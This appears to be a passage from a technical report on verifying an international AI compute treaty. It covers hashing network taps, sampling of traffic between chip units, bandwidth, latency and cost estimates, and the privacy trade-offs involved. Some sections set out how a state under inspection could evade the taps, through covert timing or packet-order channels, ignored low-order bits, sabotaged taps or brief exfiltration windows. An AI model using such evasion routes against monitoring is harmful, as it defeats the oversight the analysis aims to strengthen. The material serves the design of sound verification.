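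Baker and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the conflict. The Prover could encrypt the data and store them in the customer's country, or large customers could keep their own records and supply them when challenged. The data could be kept for only a few days if the checks found no discrepancy. The Verifier would still catch ongoing violations, but could not go back to old records after an informant came forward or inspection software improved.

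They also consider exempting customers who use only small amounts of data and taking their word instead. The Prover would then need a great many accomplices to hide a large violation among them. However, these customers might not notice if the Prover served them a smaller model than it declared and used the spare chips for something else. The Verifier would also have to check that some of these customers really exist.

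Their most promising idea for a tap-based system is to keep only a random sample. The Verifier would choose hashes soon after receiving them, without knowing what they contained, and the Prover would keep the data behind those hashes and delete the rest. At 150 frames per hash, the 100,000-chip site produces about 115 billion hashes a day. If the Verifier chose a million of them, and each required the Prover to keep 150 whole conversations of 40 kilobytes, the Prover would store 6 terabytes a day, or about 2.2 petabytes a year instead of 1,260. If the Verifier checked the entire sample, one day's records would be enough to detect a violation rate of three in a million with 95% confidence.

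Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover who learns which traffic will be sampled while the work is still in progress might change its behavior. Waiting a day before choosing the sample would avoid this, because the hashes would already fix the record of what had crossed the tap. A sample would also be easier to defend as proportionate under European law. But it would not fully satisfy customers who were promised that nothing would be kept, and exempting them would leave some traffic that nobody could check.

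### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

In August 2026, Daley argued in War on the Rocks, a security policy magazine, that improvements in verification can undermine themselves. Each additional measure may expose something of strategic value, but limiting the exposure leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents can use to demand still more intrusive measures. Better AI makes violations easier to detect, but it also helps a rival infer other things from the same data.

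Daley's example is the nuclear test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish a secret underground test from an earthquake, but they could also let inspectors spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

Daley considers an AI agreement under which both countries declare large training runs in advance. Even summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing infrastructure is, especially when combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. Daley therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state should be able to verify what the other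 side collected, kept and disclosed.

The hash-only design comes fairly close to this standard. The Prover gets a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it knows exactly what the Verifier has collected. More checking also doesn't have to reveal more content. With ten times as many challenges, the Verifier can rule out violations that are one-tenth as common, but it still receives only a list of hashes that passed. The added risk is inside the cluster, where ten times as much private data would pass through the Verifier's machines.

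Daley's argument applies more strongly to data that the Verifier can store and analyze later. Ten predictable tokens will become easier to guess from their hash as language models improve, and years of traffic volumes may reveal more to a future analyst than either side expects today. Secret random numbers and a constant rate of hashes would largely prevent both problems, but the parties would have to include them from the beginning because the Prover cannot take back hashes it has already handed over.

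The argument is most convincing for the measures that must support the taps. To rule out hidden work, the Verifier wants to know how efficiently the Prover's software uses its chips, which is a trade secret. To detect faked failures, it needs to know how often real failures occur, which is the kind of reliability data that worries Daley. The cluster could run both checks internally and release only the results, but guards, cameras and inspectors would still see the building, the equipment and the people who work there.

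## Taps at the data center's edge: bandwidth, delay, reliability and cost

An edge tap has to hash, clean and forward traffic as fast as it arrives, on links the Prover relies on for revenue. Whether affordable hardware can do this depends first on the volume of traffic. Cankaya had no measurements from a real AI data center, so he estimated the traffic from the speed of the chips.

### How much text a site sends out

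His example is a scalable unit of 32 servers with eight H100-class chips each, the same product that xAI used for Colossus 1. DeepSeek has published how fast it runs its own models on similar servers. A server that reads prompts takes in about 73,700 tokens a second, and one that writes answers produces about 14,800. If the unit keeps DeepSeek's ratio between the two, 6 of its servers read and 26 write:

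- 26 servers × 14,800 tokens = about 385,000 tokens a second
- 385,000 tokens × 250 bytes = 96 megabytes a second, or 0.77 gigabits
- 200,000 chips = 781 units, which send about 600 gigabits a second

Prompts add only about 1.8 megabytes a second per unit, because each one arrives as a single piece with little formatting. The 250 bytes leave little room for network headers, which would add roughly another fifth if every token traveled in its own frame.

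Text needs little bandwidth because a model does so much arithmetic for each character. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 810 billion operations to write one token, which is about four characters long. Without its packaging, the text from a whole unit would come to 1.5 megabytes a second, less than 2% of the estimate. If each message carried ten tokens, as Cankaya and colleagues recommend to protect hashes against guessing, the site's 600 gigabits would shrink to about 70.

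The gateway paper's figure of 320 gigabits a second for 100,000 chips is close to this estimate, but both use DeepSeek's numbers, so the match is only weak evidence that either is right. Cankaya calls his result a minimum because a data center may also exchange bulkier data with the outside world. He therefore multiplies it by 100 and plans for 60 terabits a second.

### Images, agents and files

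A capacity of 60 terabits a second divided among 200,000 chips gives each chip 300 megabits a second, of which packaged text uses about 3. Images would probably fit too. Cankaya estimates that they produce about 300 times as much data per chip-hour as language models, which would exceed the capacity if it applied to packaged text. But he appears to be comparing images with bare text, and packaging makes streamed text about 60 times larger. Images would then need about five times the text estimate, or 3 terabits a second. Video also fits. A 4K film streams at roughly 25 megabits a second, so each chip would have to generate 12 films at once in real time to fill its share.

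Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, can reverse the usual proportions of incoming and outgoing data, because the whole history of a task may enter the data center again at every step. Suppose each step sends in 100,000 tokens and gets 500 back. A unit generating tokens at full speed would handle 770 steps a second, and the whole site would take in about 1.9 terabits a second. If the agents' browsers also ran inside the tapped boundary and loaded a 2.5-megabyte web page at every step, they would add 12 terabits a second. Both assumptions are deliberately high, and the total is still a quarter of the margin.

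Transferring large files takes little bandwidth if the operator can wait. The 60-terabyte training dataset from the earlier pod example would take an hour to transfer at 133 gigabits per second.

### Training across several sites

The hundredfold margin is far too small for sites that train a model together. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes large training jobs as outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. The company has built a dedicated optical network between its AI sites and added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in the United States in one year. Scott Guthrie, who heads its cloud and AI business, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Satya Nadella* that two neighboring sites would share a "one petabit network". He did not explain exactly what the figure measures, but if it means a petabit per second, it is 17 times Cankaya's margin.

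Meta's links are larger still. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives capacities of 16 to 48 petabits a second between pairs of data center regions. Its *10X Backbone* (2025) says one pair of fibers can carry 51.2 terabits a second, so two pairs could carry more than Cankaya allows for an entire site.

These figures are capacities, not measured traffic, and the links also carry work other than training. The bandwidth training needs depends on the model and the method. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, for a model with 72 trillion parameters. Neighboring sites would need 6 petabits a second in each direction to exchange gradients quickly enough. *CrossPipe* (2025) simulated training Llama 3 405B across data centers and found that a link of 64 gigabytes a second, or about half a terabit a second,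 made training only 1.3 times slower than at a single site. Its method places different layers of the model at different sites, and Llama 3 405B is about 180 times smaller than Epoch's model.

The table scales up Cankaya's hardware, with one FPGA and two transceivers for every 400 gigabits a second. (A transceiver converts between light and electrical signals.)

| Traffic or link | Capacity | Compared with the 60-terabit margin | FPGAs | Parts |
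|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from 200,000 chips | 0.6 terabits a second | 1/100 | 2 | $12,000 |
| Cankaya's margin | 60 terabits | 1 | 150 | $885,000 |
| Microsoft's shared network | 1 petabit | 17 times | 2,500 | $15 million |
| One link in Epoch AI's scenario | 6 petabits | 100 times | 15,000 | $89 million |
| Meta's links between two regions | 16 to 48 petabits | 270 to 800 times | 40,000 to 120,000 | $240 million to $710 million |

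Each site in Epoch AI's scenario has two neighbors, so tapping both links at all 23 sites would cost about $4.1 billion. That is ten times what Epoch expects the fiber network to cost, but less than 2% of the roughly $240 billion for the buildings and AI racks.

Storing the data would be harder than hashing it. A capacity of one petabit per second, if fully used, would fill nearly 400,000 of the 28-terabyte disks from the earlier storage estimate every day. Instead, the Prover would have to regenerate challenged gradients by replay, or the Verifier would have to sample the traffic as it passed. Drawing the boundary around all the linked sites would not reduce this traffic.

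Better networks might reduce the load. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes letting each site send its model once, while devices in the network copy it to the other sites. FPGAs at the receiving end would combine the incoming streams into one. A tap behind such an FPGA would record less, but it would hash the combined data from several sites, so the Prover would need records from all those sites to answer a challenge.

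The hundredfold margin looks generous for a site that only serves users. If a site shares a training run with other sites, no one can estimate the cost of edge taps there without first measuring the traffic on the links between them.

### What an ordinary FPGA can handle

The twelve SHA-3 circuits described earlier fill 13% of a mid-range FPGA and process about 34 gigabits a second each. Cankaya estimates that together they keep up with a 400-gigabit link. Parsing the headers takes another 5% to 10% of the chip, so hashing and parsing together fill less than a quarter of it. Researchers demonstrated header parsing at 686 gigabits a second on a single FPGA in 2011 and at over a terabit a second in 2018.

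Each step of a hash calculation depends on the one before, so the twelve circuits cannot share the work on a single hash. Instead, the tap has to give each circuit a whole group of frames in turn. A group of 150 frames of 200 bytes each arrives in 0.6 microseconds and takes a circuit 7 microseconds to hash, so twelve circuits are just enough.

Hashing every frame separately would waste capacity. SHA-3 processes data in 136-byte blocks, so a 200-byte payload occupies two blocks and leaves about a quarter of the space empty. Twelve circuits would then handle only about 300 gigabits a second, so the tap would need sixteen. Hashing both directions of a full link would also double the logic, to just under half the chip.

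Memory may be more of a problem. To hold a 400-gigabit stream for 100 milliseconds, the tap needs 5 gigabytes of memory, far more than a mid-range FPGA contains. It also has to write and read that memory at a combined 100 gigabytes a second. Separate memory chips can meet both requirements, but they make the device larger and more complex.

### What the stock exchange precedent establishes

Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has used FPGA-based capture for years. A 2020 case study by the manufacturer Arista describes 60 devices that record every packet entering and leaving the network where traders' computers connect to the exchange. Each device has an FPGA and 32 gigabytes of memory to absorb bursts of trading, and timestamps packets to within a billionth of a second. The devices went live in the summer of 2017 after a six-month rollout, according to the trade publication A-Team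 Insight.

The scale is fairly large even for an AI data center. Slides from Deutsche Börse (2018) show more than 260 individually captured lines and over 500 capture ports. If all the ports ran at 10 gigabits a second, the speed Arista gives for the lines, they could take in about 5 terabits a second, eight times the estimate for text from 200,000 chips. Vendors also sell faster taps, including some for 400-gigabit links.

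But the exchange's taps are passive, so if one fails, the exchange loses part of a record and trading continues. They don't rewrite headers, hold packets back or hash the traffic for a rival to check. The exchange also owns the network, chose the equipment and wants an accurate record. Traders may have reasons to hide what they do, but they don't run the exchange's data center, whereas the party under suspicion in a treaty runs its own.

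Active use has a smaller precedent. In another case study, Arista reports that an investment bank placed devices from the same family directly in the path of its trading data, where they timestamp packets and control where they go. This shows that such hardware can carry live traffic for a demanding customer. However, the bank was using its own hardware on its own network, and both case studies come from Arista, which sells the devices.

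### What the parts cost

Cankaya's cost estimate is short:

- 60 terabits a second / 400 gigabits = 150 FPGAs, at $5,000 each = $750,000
- 300 transceivers, at $450 each = $135,000
- total = $885,000, or about 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that Colossus 1 cost

The count assumes that every tapped link is full. But operators leave room for peaks and keep spare links in case one fails, and the Verifier has to tap the spare links too. A site with a hundred 400-gigabit links needs a hundred taps even if two links could carry all its traffic. The price therefore depends more on how many links the site has than on how much traffic its users generate.

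The sum also leaves out most of a finished device: the circuit board, the memory for holding packets, the power supply and the sealed case. It doesn't include the Prover's re-timers, the machines that generate shared random numbers, the extra taps that let each side watch the other's equipment, or spares. The FPGA's ports may need additional chips to work with 400-gigabit transceivers. A long-distance fiber can carry 64 signals, each in a different color of light, and the tap would have to sit after the equipment that separates them. Engineers, inspectors and guards cost extra, as do the disks and the verification cluster.

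Taps would still be a small share of the site's cost at a much higher price, at least for a site that serves users. If each finished tap cost $100,000, or 20 times the price of its FPGA, 150 of them would cost $15 million, which is 0.16% of the site's cost. Replacing each tap with three such devices would raise this to about 0.5%, still below Cankaya's preferred ceiling of 1%. Staff and physical security could easily cost more than the taps.

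Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time. That seems plausible for a single server with one tap, but it is little help in predicting the cost of a device that a hostile intelligence service has tried and failed to break.

### What users would notice

An active tap holds packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds so that their timing can't carry a message. It delays both the request and the answer, which adds 20 to 200 milliseconds in total. In a streamed answer, the user waits that much longer for the first word, but the rest appears at the normal pace because every token is delayed by the same amount. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 1,000-token answer takes 30 seconds, so the tap adds at most 0.7%.

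Opening a new connection takes its own round trip, which could double the wait. The Prover can avoid this by keeping connections open between the machines on either side of the tap.

The delay recurs every time an agent calls a tool outside the data center and waits for the result. Over 200 calls, it adds between 4 and 40 seconds. Few people would mind that in a task that takes an hour, but the delay matters more in quick exchanges. A model needs about 0.3 seconds to write a ten-token command, so another 0.2 seconds makes that step two-thirds longer. Operators could avoid most of this delay by running the tools inside the tapped boundary. That doesn't help in a spoken conversation, where the other speaker is outside and an extra 0.2 seconds before each reply would be noticeable.

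A shorter hold would reduce the delay for users but let the Prover send more hidden information. Cutting the hold from 100 milliseconds to 10 raises the rate at which the Prover can signal through the number of packets on a 100-gigabit link from about 0.2 to 1.9 kilobits a second, as calculated by the gateway paper's method. The parties could set different holds for different services and reserve the shortest for speech.

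Added delay could hurt training across sites much more than it would hurt any user. The trade publication Data Center Frontier, in *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, describes predictable, low delay as crucial for keeping several sites synchronized. In Epoch AI's scenario, 23 sites compute for about 5 seconds, then take 220 milliseconds to exchange their gradients. If each site held the data once for 10 milliseconds, the exchange would take about twice as long. With 100-millisecond holds, it would take about 2.5 seconds and could lengthen the whole run by nearly half, unless the chips could keep computing during the exchange.

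Other ways of dividing the training work tolerate delay better. In *CrossPipe*'s simulations, delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds between sites had little effect because each stage of the model computed for about 109 milliseconds at a time. A treaty that put active taps between training sites might lead developers to use these methods. Passive taps would avoid the delay, but they couldn't remove hidden messages.

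### When a tap fails

When an active tap stops working, the link stops too. Cankaya illustrates the potential loss with a scalable unit that generates 50 billion tokens a day, which would bring in $100,000 at $2 per million tokens. His own speed estimate of 385,000 tokens a second gives only 33 billion tokens a day, or about $67,000. At that lower rate, 200,000 chips at full load would bring in $52 million a day.

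If 150 taps share this traffic equally, each one carries about $14,400 of revenue an hour. If a tap failed, the Prover would lose as much revenue as the tap's FPGA costs within about 20 minutes, so spare taps are well worth buying. If each tap fails once in ten years on average and takes four hours to replace, the site would have 15 failures a year and lose about $870,000 in revenue, nearly as much as all the parts cost. If every tap had a standby, both would be out of service at the same time less than once in 700 years. This assumes that taps fail independently, but a software error present in every tap could make both fail together.

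Switching to a standby is harder for an active tap than for a plain cable. A standby without the failed tap's table of rewritten ports and sequence numbers would break every open connection, so users' answers would stop and they would have to ask again. The two taps therefore have to share their tables continuously, which adds another link that both parties must be able to check. Cankaya doesn't expect reliability to be an issue, because engineers have mostly solved the problem for more complicated network equipment, but that equipment doesn't have to stop whenever processors from rival supply chains produce different results.

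Even with standbys, the treaty has to specify what happens when no working tap is left on a link. Companies often install inline equipment with a bypass that lets traffic through if the equipment loses power. Under a treaty, such a bypass would give the Prover a reason to sabotage the taps. Even a brief power failure would be enough, because a one-terabyte model could leave unrecorded over a 400-gigabit-per-second link in 20 seconds.

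Stopping the traffic is safer for the Verifier, but it also lets the Verifier shut down a rival's AI services. The Verifier supplies the devices, so it could hide a command in them that makes them all fail during a crisis. Standbys from the same supplier would not help. A Prover whose hospitals or armed forces relied on the site would probably insist on a way to restore service without the Verifier's consent.

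One compromise is to fall back on a passive tap. The link would stay open and the Verifier would still get hashes, but nothing would clean the headers or fix the packet order. By the earlier estimate, packet order alone could in theory carry 1.1 gigabits a second of hidden data on a 100-gigabit link, or about 500 gigabytes in an hour. So the fallback would have to be slow, last only minutes and leave a record visible to both sides, and a Prover that needed it every week would have to explain why.

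## Taps inside the data center: light budgets, copper links and sampling

A site that only answers users needs few, if any, internal taps. Cankaya would draw the monitored boundary around units of a few hundred chips, so that intermediate results stay inside a unit and only text and files cross the boundary. A large training run joins tens or hundreds of these units into one computation, so the Verifier must either widen the boundary to contain the whole run or tap the links that carry gradients between units.

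Taps on those links would have to be passive to avoid delaying the chips, so they would take some of the light that the receiver needs.

### How much light a link can lose

Engineers measure lost light in decibels so they can add up the losses along a link. A loss of 3 dB leaves half the light, and 6 dB leaves a quarter. FOA's *Testing Fiber Optic Couplers, Splitters Or Other Passive Devices* applies the same rule to splitters, where each halving of the light is a 3 dB loss. Engineers measure absolute power in dBm, which compares a signal with one milliwatt, so 0 dBm is one milliwatt and −3 dBm is half a milliwatt.

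DR4, a common 400-gigabit link, uses single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path through it. The IEEE standard allows such a link to lose 3.0 dB between transmitter and receiver. This is consistent with the figures in Corning's *Network Performance* (2024), where the weakest permitted transmitter sends −2.9 dBm and the receiver must work down to −5.9 dBm. According to Cankaya, the limit falls to 2.7 dB if the connectors reflect too much light.

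A 90/10 splitter passes on 90% of the light and sends 10% to the tap. In theory, the live link loses 0.46 dB. Imperfections in the splitter can add 0.2 dB, and the two joints between the splitter and the fiber add another 0.1 dB. The table uses Cankaya's values for a 100-meter link. Nvidia's reference design has four connectors per link because the cable passes through two patch panels, while a direct cable has two connectors.

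| | Four connectors | Two connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted loss | 3.00 dB | 3.00 dB |
| Connectors, at 0.35 dB each | 1.40 dB | 0.70 dB |
| 100 meters of fiber | 0.04 dB | 0.04 dB |
| 90/10 splitter | 0.76 dB | 0.76 dB |
| Margin left | 0.80 dB | 1.50 dB |
| Margin left with a 95/5 splitter | 1.04 dB | 1.74 dB |

Cankaya considers both splitters feasible with either kind of cabling. But he classes any margin between 0.5 and 1.5 dB as marginal, and both splitters fall in that range with four connectors. Links between units may also pass through more patch panels, and two more connectors would reduce the margin for a 90/10 splitter to 0.1 dB.

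Real equipment often does better than the standard requires. Corning tested several types of 400-gigabit transceivers with 50/50 splitters, which by this calculation would use up more than the whole 3 dB. All of them worked, with 4 to 9 dB to spare. One DR4 receiver made no errors at −11.0 dBm, less than a third of the light that the standard guarantees it. One reason may be that the Ethernet standards group bases its calculations on the worst fiber that the specifications permit, which is hard to find, according to a message on the group's mailing list (IEEE 802.3, 2024).

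Corning sells taps, however, and it tested a small number of transceivers in a laboratory. A data center has hundreds of thousands of links, some with dirty connectors or aging lasers. Cankaya cites measurements that Meta's engineers published in 2025 for one common type of transceiver. On 99% of the links, the weakest signal of the day was at least −3.42 dBm, but the worst links received less than −8 dBm. If DR4's minimum of −5.9 dBm applied to these links, 99% of them would have at least 2.5 dB to spare, so a splitter would endanger only some of the remaining 1% (2,000 links on a site with 200,000).

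Amazon Web Services similarly reports that it once accepted slightly smaller margins in its own network. These seemed harmless in theory, but they had a real and lasting effect across tens of millions of links.

Even a brief fault on one link can interrupt a training run, because all the chips depend on one another. If each splitter caused one extra interruption per century, 200,000 tapped links would add 2,000 a year, or more than five a day. By the earlier estimate, a site with 200,000 chips would already have about 96 interruptions a day, so the increase would be noticeable but tolerable. Nobody has published the actual rate for splitters. Before installing splitters, technicians could measure every link and repair the weakest ones.

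### What remains for the tap

A splitter that sends most of the light to the live link leaves little for the tap. DR4 transmitters typically send between 0 and +3 dBm on each fiber. A tap would receive −10 to −7 dBm behind a 90/10 splitter and −13 to −10 dBm behind a 95/5 splitter. The table compares these levels with the power that three kinds of receiver need. A negative margin means the signal is too weak to read reliably.

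| Receiver in the tap | Signal it needs | Margin at 90/10 | Margin at 95/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photodiode, good laboratory result for 400-gigabit links | −9.7 dBm | −0.3 to +2.7 dB | −3.3 to −0.3 dB |
| Avalanche photodiode, already in production | −12.1 dBm | +2.1 to +5.1 dB | −0.9 to +2.1 dB |
| Ordinary photodiode, best laboratory result for the next generation of links | −4.8 dBm | −5.2 to −2.2 dB | −8.2 to −5.2 dB |

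Cankaya's figures support using ordinary photodiodes only with the 90/10 splitter, although he writes that they might be sufficient for both splitters. An avalanche photodiode, which amplifies the current inside the detector, has margin to spare with the 90/10 splitter and works with the 95/5 splitter in most cases. These margins don't account for losses from imperfections in the splitter, any connectors in front of it, or the optical switch that the sampling scheme needs between the splitter and the receiver.

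The next generation of links changes its signal about 112 billion times a second, twice as often as DR4, so each change contains less light. The tap would then need an amplifier, which also amplifies noise, and it is uncertain whether the resulting signal would be readable. The engineering firm Amodo Design is investigating passive splitting at both speeds, and Cankaya says the results will determine whether internal taps can be deployed quickly and cheaply.

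### Multimode fiber and Google's two-way fiber

Multimode fiber has a core about five times wider than single-mode fiber and works with cheaper lasers. Light takes many paths of different lengths through the wide core, so each pulse spreads out as it travels, which limits the range. Cisco specifies 50 meters for one of its 400-gigabit multimode transceivers and 500 meters for the single-mode DR4 version.

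The permitted loss is smaller too. TSCOM's *introduction of the fiber loss budget standard*, a manufacturer's guide, gives a limit of 1.9 dB for 400-gigabit multimode links. Four connectors and 50 meters of fiber use up 1.55 dB, leaving 0.35 dB, which is less than the loss from even a 95/5 splitter. With two connectors, a 95/5 splitter fits within the limit and leaves about 0.5 dB. But the tap would receive only a twentieth of the light, and according to Cankaya, no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength these links use.

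He therefore suggests replacing multimode with single-mode equipment on one level of the network, since traffic that passes through several levels needs only one tappable link on its path. He estimates that this would cost about 0.1% of the data center's price if ordered from the start, and about 1% as a retrofit. Another option is a custom device between each transceiver and its socket that would copy the electrical signal before it becomes light, but nobody appears to have built one for this purpose. The problem may shrink as operators replace their equipment, because the industry is moving to single-mode fiber for higher speeds.

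Google's TPU pods already use single-mode fiber, but they send light of the same color in both directions through one fiber. A circulator at each end separates the two directions and uses up some of the permitted loss. The optical switches between groups of chips use up much of the rest. A splitter's loss would have to fit within what remains, and the tap would also need its own circulators.

Replacing these transceivers with ordinary ones would give each direction its own fiber. But each link would then occupy twice as many ports on the optical switches, which Google chose its design to avoid. Cankaya suggests that faster transceivers could carry the same traffic over half as many links, so Google would need no additional switches.

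### Copper links

The fastest links inside a rack are copper, which only an active device can tap. At 224 gigabits a second, a copper link can lose up to 45 dB, so the receiver can get as little as about 1/32,000 of the transmitted power. To recover the bits, a tap would need the same elaborate signal processing as the receiver.

Cankaya considers two places for the tap. The chips in a rack exchange data through switches, and the switch chip already holds the data as bits, so its maker could add an output that copies some of them. Alternatively, technicians could insert a retimer, a chip that receives a degraded signal, recovers the bits and sends them on as a fresh signal.

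| | Modified switch | Modified retimer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for live traffic | None | About 60 nanoseconds per retimer, probably more at 224 gigabits a second |
| Who must cooperate | The maker of the switch, such as Nvidia for NVLink | A maker of retimers |
| What must change | The switch chip itself | The retimer needs an output for the copied bits |
| Time before manufacture can begin | At least a year | At least a year |

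Light takes about 60 nanoseconds to travel through 12 meters of fiber, which is several times the length of a cable inside a rack. A message from one chip to another would be delayed twice, because it would pass through a retimer both before and after the switch. A rack would also need many retimers. The 260 terabytes a second inside Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack correspond to about 10,000 signals of 200 gigabits a second each.

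The modified switch is technically better, but only the switch's maker can build it. If that company is in the Prover's country, the Verifier has little reason to believe that the chip copies everything it should. Retimers come from other companies, so a Verifier might find one that it trusts more. However, a retimer sits in the path of live traffic and could alter data or break the link. On fiber, each side can use passive splitters to watch what the other's device receives and sends. Passive splitters don't work on copper, so copper taps need a chip that both sides trust.

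### One link at a time

The links between units carry too much traffic to record in full. In Cankaya's example, a unit of 256 chips exchanges 204.8 terabits a second with other units, enough to fill a 28-terabyte disk in about 1.1 seconds.

The example has eight switches with 64 ports each, or 512 ports. Half of each switch's ports connect to the unit's own chips and half connect to other units, which is the usual arrangement when operators want all chips to be able to send at full speed at the same time. Only the 256 links to other units need taps. Together they carry 102.4 terabits per second in each direction, or 204.8 in total.

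Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every one of these links but recording only one link at a time:

1. The splitters lead a small share of the light from all 256 links to an optical switch.
2. The switch connects one randomly chosen link to a receiver and leaves the others disconnected.
3. An FPGA records a short stretch of the traffic, along with the time.

One link carries 400 gigabits a second in each direction, so a tap that reads one direction covers about 0.2% of the total. Cankaya assumes that the tap keeps 0.01% of the total, or about 20 gigabits a second, so it would record only a twentieth of the time. The Prover must not be able to tell which link the switch has selected.

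Cankaya's count treats each link as a single fiber, but a DR4 link has four fibers in each direction. Only the outgoing direction needs taps, because incoming traffic passes the taps of the unit that sent it. Even so, 256 links take 1,024 splitters. The transceiver also spreads the data across all four fibers, so a recording of one fiber would contain only fragments. The sampler would need four optical switches that always select the same link. Some other transceivers would avoid this problem because they send the four signals through one fiber as four colors. Cankaya lists the problem as unresolved.

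### Long and short violations

The chance that this sampling catches a violation depends mainly on how long the violation lasts. Suppose the tap selects a random link once a second and records it for a twentieth of a second. If one link carries undeclared traffic continuously, each recording has a 1 in 256 chance of catching it. The earlier formula for random challenges then gives the first three rows of the table.

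| Undeclared traffic | Chance that at least one recording contains some of it |
|---|---|
| One link for one second | 0.4% |
| One link for one minute | 21% |
| One link for one hour | over 99.9% |
| All 256 links for one second | nearly 100% |
| Economical training over one link for one day | 11% |
| Economical training over one link for three months | over 99.9% |

The last two rows use the heavily compressed training that Scher and Thiergart considered. Each group of chips would send about 8 gigabytes every 10 minutes, which takes 0.16 seconds on a 400-gigabit link. Each transfer has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being recorded, but a three-month run makes about 12,500 transfers, so the tap would record about 10.

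Shorter, more frequent recordings would make brief violations easier to catch. If the tap made ten recordings a second, each a tenth as long, it would store the same amount of data, but the chance of catching at least part of one minute of traffic on one link would rise from 21% to 90%. The tap would need an optical switch that can change links that quickly. Each recording would still contain 250 megabytes, far more than needed to distinguish one computation from another.

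Sampling is still likely to miss anything that happens only once. A 50-gigabyte model crosses a 400-gigabit-per-second link in one second, so the chance of catching the transfer is 0.4%. All these figures also assume that the Verifier can recognize undeclared traffic once the tap has recorded it.

### Matching a recording to a declared job

A recording of gradients does not show which job they came from. Cankaya proposes that the Prover label every transfer with the job, the kind of data (gradients, activations or cached attention data), the model layer, and the training step or position in the text. The labels would be very small compared with the data.

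The label identifies what the verification cluster should recompute. The cluster loads the declared model from that step, processes the declared training data, and compares the resulting gradients with the recording. If the label were false, the two would not match. Without labels, the cluster would have to search everything the declared job produced. At the pace of the Llama run described earlier, a group of 128 chips would exchange 812 gigabytes of gradients 1.25 million times in three months, or about an exabyte.

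The labels may need more detail than Cankaya lists. Chips often add up gradients in stages, so a link may carry the sum from only some of the chips. The label would then also have to identify which chips that sum includes.

Repeating the computation can take far longer than recording it, because operators don't save the model after every step. If they save it every 100 steps, the cluster has to repeat up to 99 steps to reach the recorded one. For a run on 16,384 chips with steps of 6.2 seconds, 99 steps would take about 2,800 chip-hours, or 13 hours on a cluster of 216 equally fast chips. A Verifier could check only a few such recordings a week. It could first compare the labels with the declared schedule, then choose a few recordings at random to replay.

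The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences, so it can't use hashes. Cankaya suggests that the tap store the recorded numbers themselves instead. He thinks exact replay might become possible if the Prover logged enough details about its software, but calls this more speculative. Approximate matching should still reveal an entirely different computation, because two unrelated lists of millions of numbers won't match by chance.

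But tolerance in the comparison leaves room for hidden data here too. If the comparison ignored the last bit of every 16-bit number, those bits could carry 12.8 terabits a second for each unit, while the low-bandwidth training described above needs only about 100 megabits a second per group. To rule out a second job communicating through the ignored bits, the Verifier would need nearly exact replay or the separate accounting for chip time. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of matching unsolved and also list the design of suitable taps as an open research problem.

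### Hashing all the storage traffic

Sampling misses one-time transfers such as the loading of an undeclared model from storage, so Cankaya wants the taps on the storage fabric to hash everything. Keeping a full copy of this traffic would take at least as much storage as the data center has, but the Prover doesn't need to save a file again each time the chips read it. It just has to keep the file until the Verifier has checked it, or longer.

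Full hashing is practical because storage links are idle most of the time. A unit's 128 storage ports could carry 25.6 terabits a second, but DeepSeek reported average traffic of about 3 gigabytes a second, with peaks of about 40. Based on this, Cankaya assumes the links run at 6% of capacity on average. He would provide enough processors for twice that, or about 3 terabits a second per unit, and let several units share them to even out the peaks.

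The Prover would then have to avoid using all its storage links at full speed at once, which seems a mild restriction. At 3 terabits a second, loading a one-terabyte model into a unit takes 2.7 seconds instead of 0.3. Checkpoints can also be stored more slowly, because the chips can copy them into nearby memory and send them to storage over the next hundred training steps. The taps would detect it if the Prover exceeded the agreed rate.

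### What internal taps cost

Cankaya compares his estimates with a price of about $12 million per unit, which he derives from the cost of Colossus 1. Sampling between units requires an optical switch for $10,000 to $15,000, an FPGA for $5,000, and splitters, receivers and other parts. He rounds the total up to $25,000, or 0.2% of the unit price.

Deeper in the network, the operator may have to replace multimode transceivers before installing taps. The 256 links have 512 ends, and each $585 twin transceiver serves two. This adds about $150,000 and brings the total to 1.5%.

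For storage taps, Cankaya's note gives 0.3% to 0.5% in one place and 0.6% to 0.75% in another. The gap comes from new transceivers:

- three to six FPGAs: $15,000 to $30,000
- 64 receivers: $20,000, or $30,000 for complete transceivers
- total without replacing the operator's transceivers: $35,000 to $60,000, or 0.3% to 0.5%
- 64 twin transceivers at $585 each: about $37,000
- total with replacement: $72,000 to $97,000, or 0.6% to 0.8%

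The note gives the higher range for a storage network that already has tappable fiber, but the listed parts reach that range only if the operator has to replace transceivers.

| Taps | Cost per unit | Share of the unit's price | Cost for 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling between units | $25,000 | 0.2% | $20 million |
| Sampling deeper in the network, with new transceivers | $175,000 | 1.5% | $137 million |
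| Storage, existing transceivers | $35,000 to $60,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% | $27 million to $47 million |
| Storage, with new transceivers | $72,000 to $97,000 | 0.6% to 0.8% | $57 million to $76 million |

Several of these figures are probably too low. Using four optical switches instead of one would raise the cost of sampling between units to $50,000–$75,000 (0.4%–0.6%). The storage estimate also assumes fewer FPGAs for the same traffic than Cankaya's estimate for the edge does. At one FPGA per 400 gigabits a second, a unit would need eight, which would add $10,000–$25,000.

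The largest cost left out is the disks for the recorded samples. At 20 gigabits a second, a unit's tap produces 221 terabytes a day. A week of recordings would fill 56 disks of 28 terabytes, which cost about €28,000 at the price used earlier, roughly as much as the tap. A year of recordings would cost over €1.4 million, more than a tenth of the unit's price. The Verifier would therefore have to check and delete most samples within days or weeks, or record much less than 0.01%.

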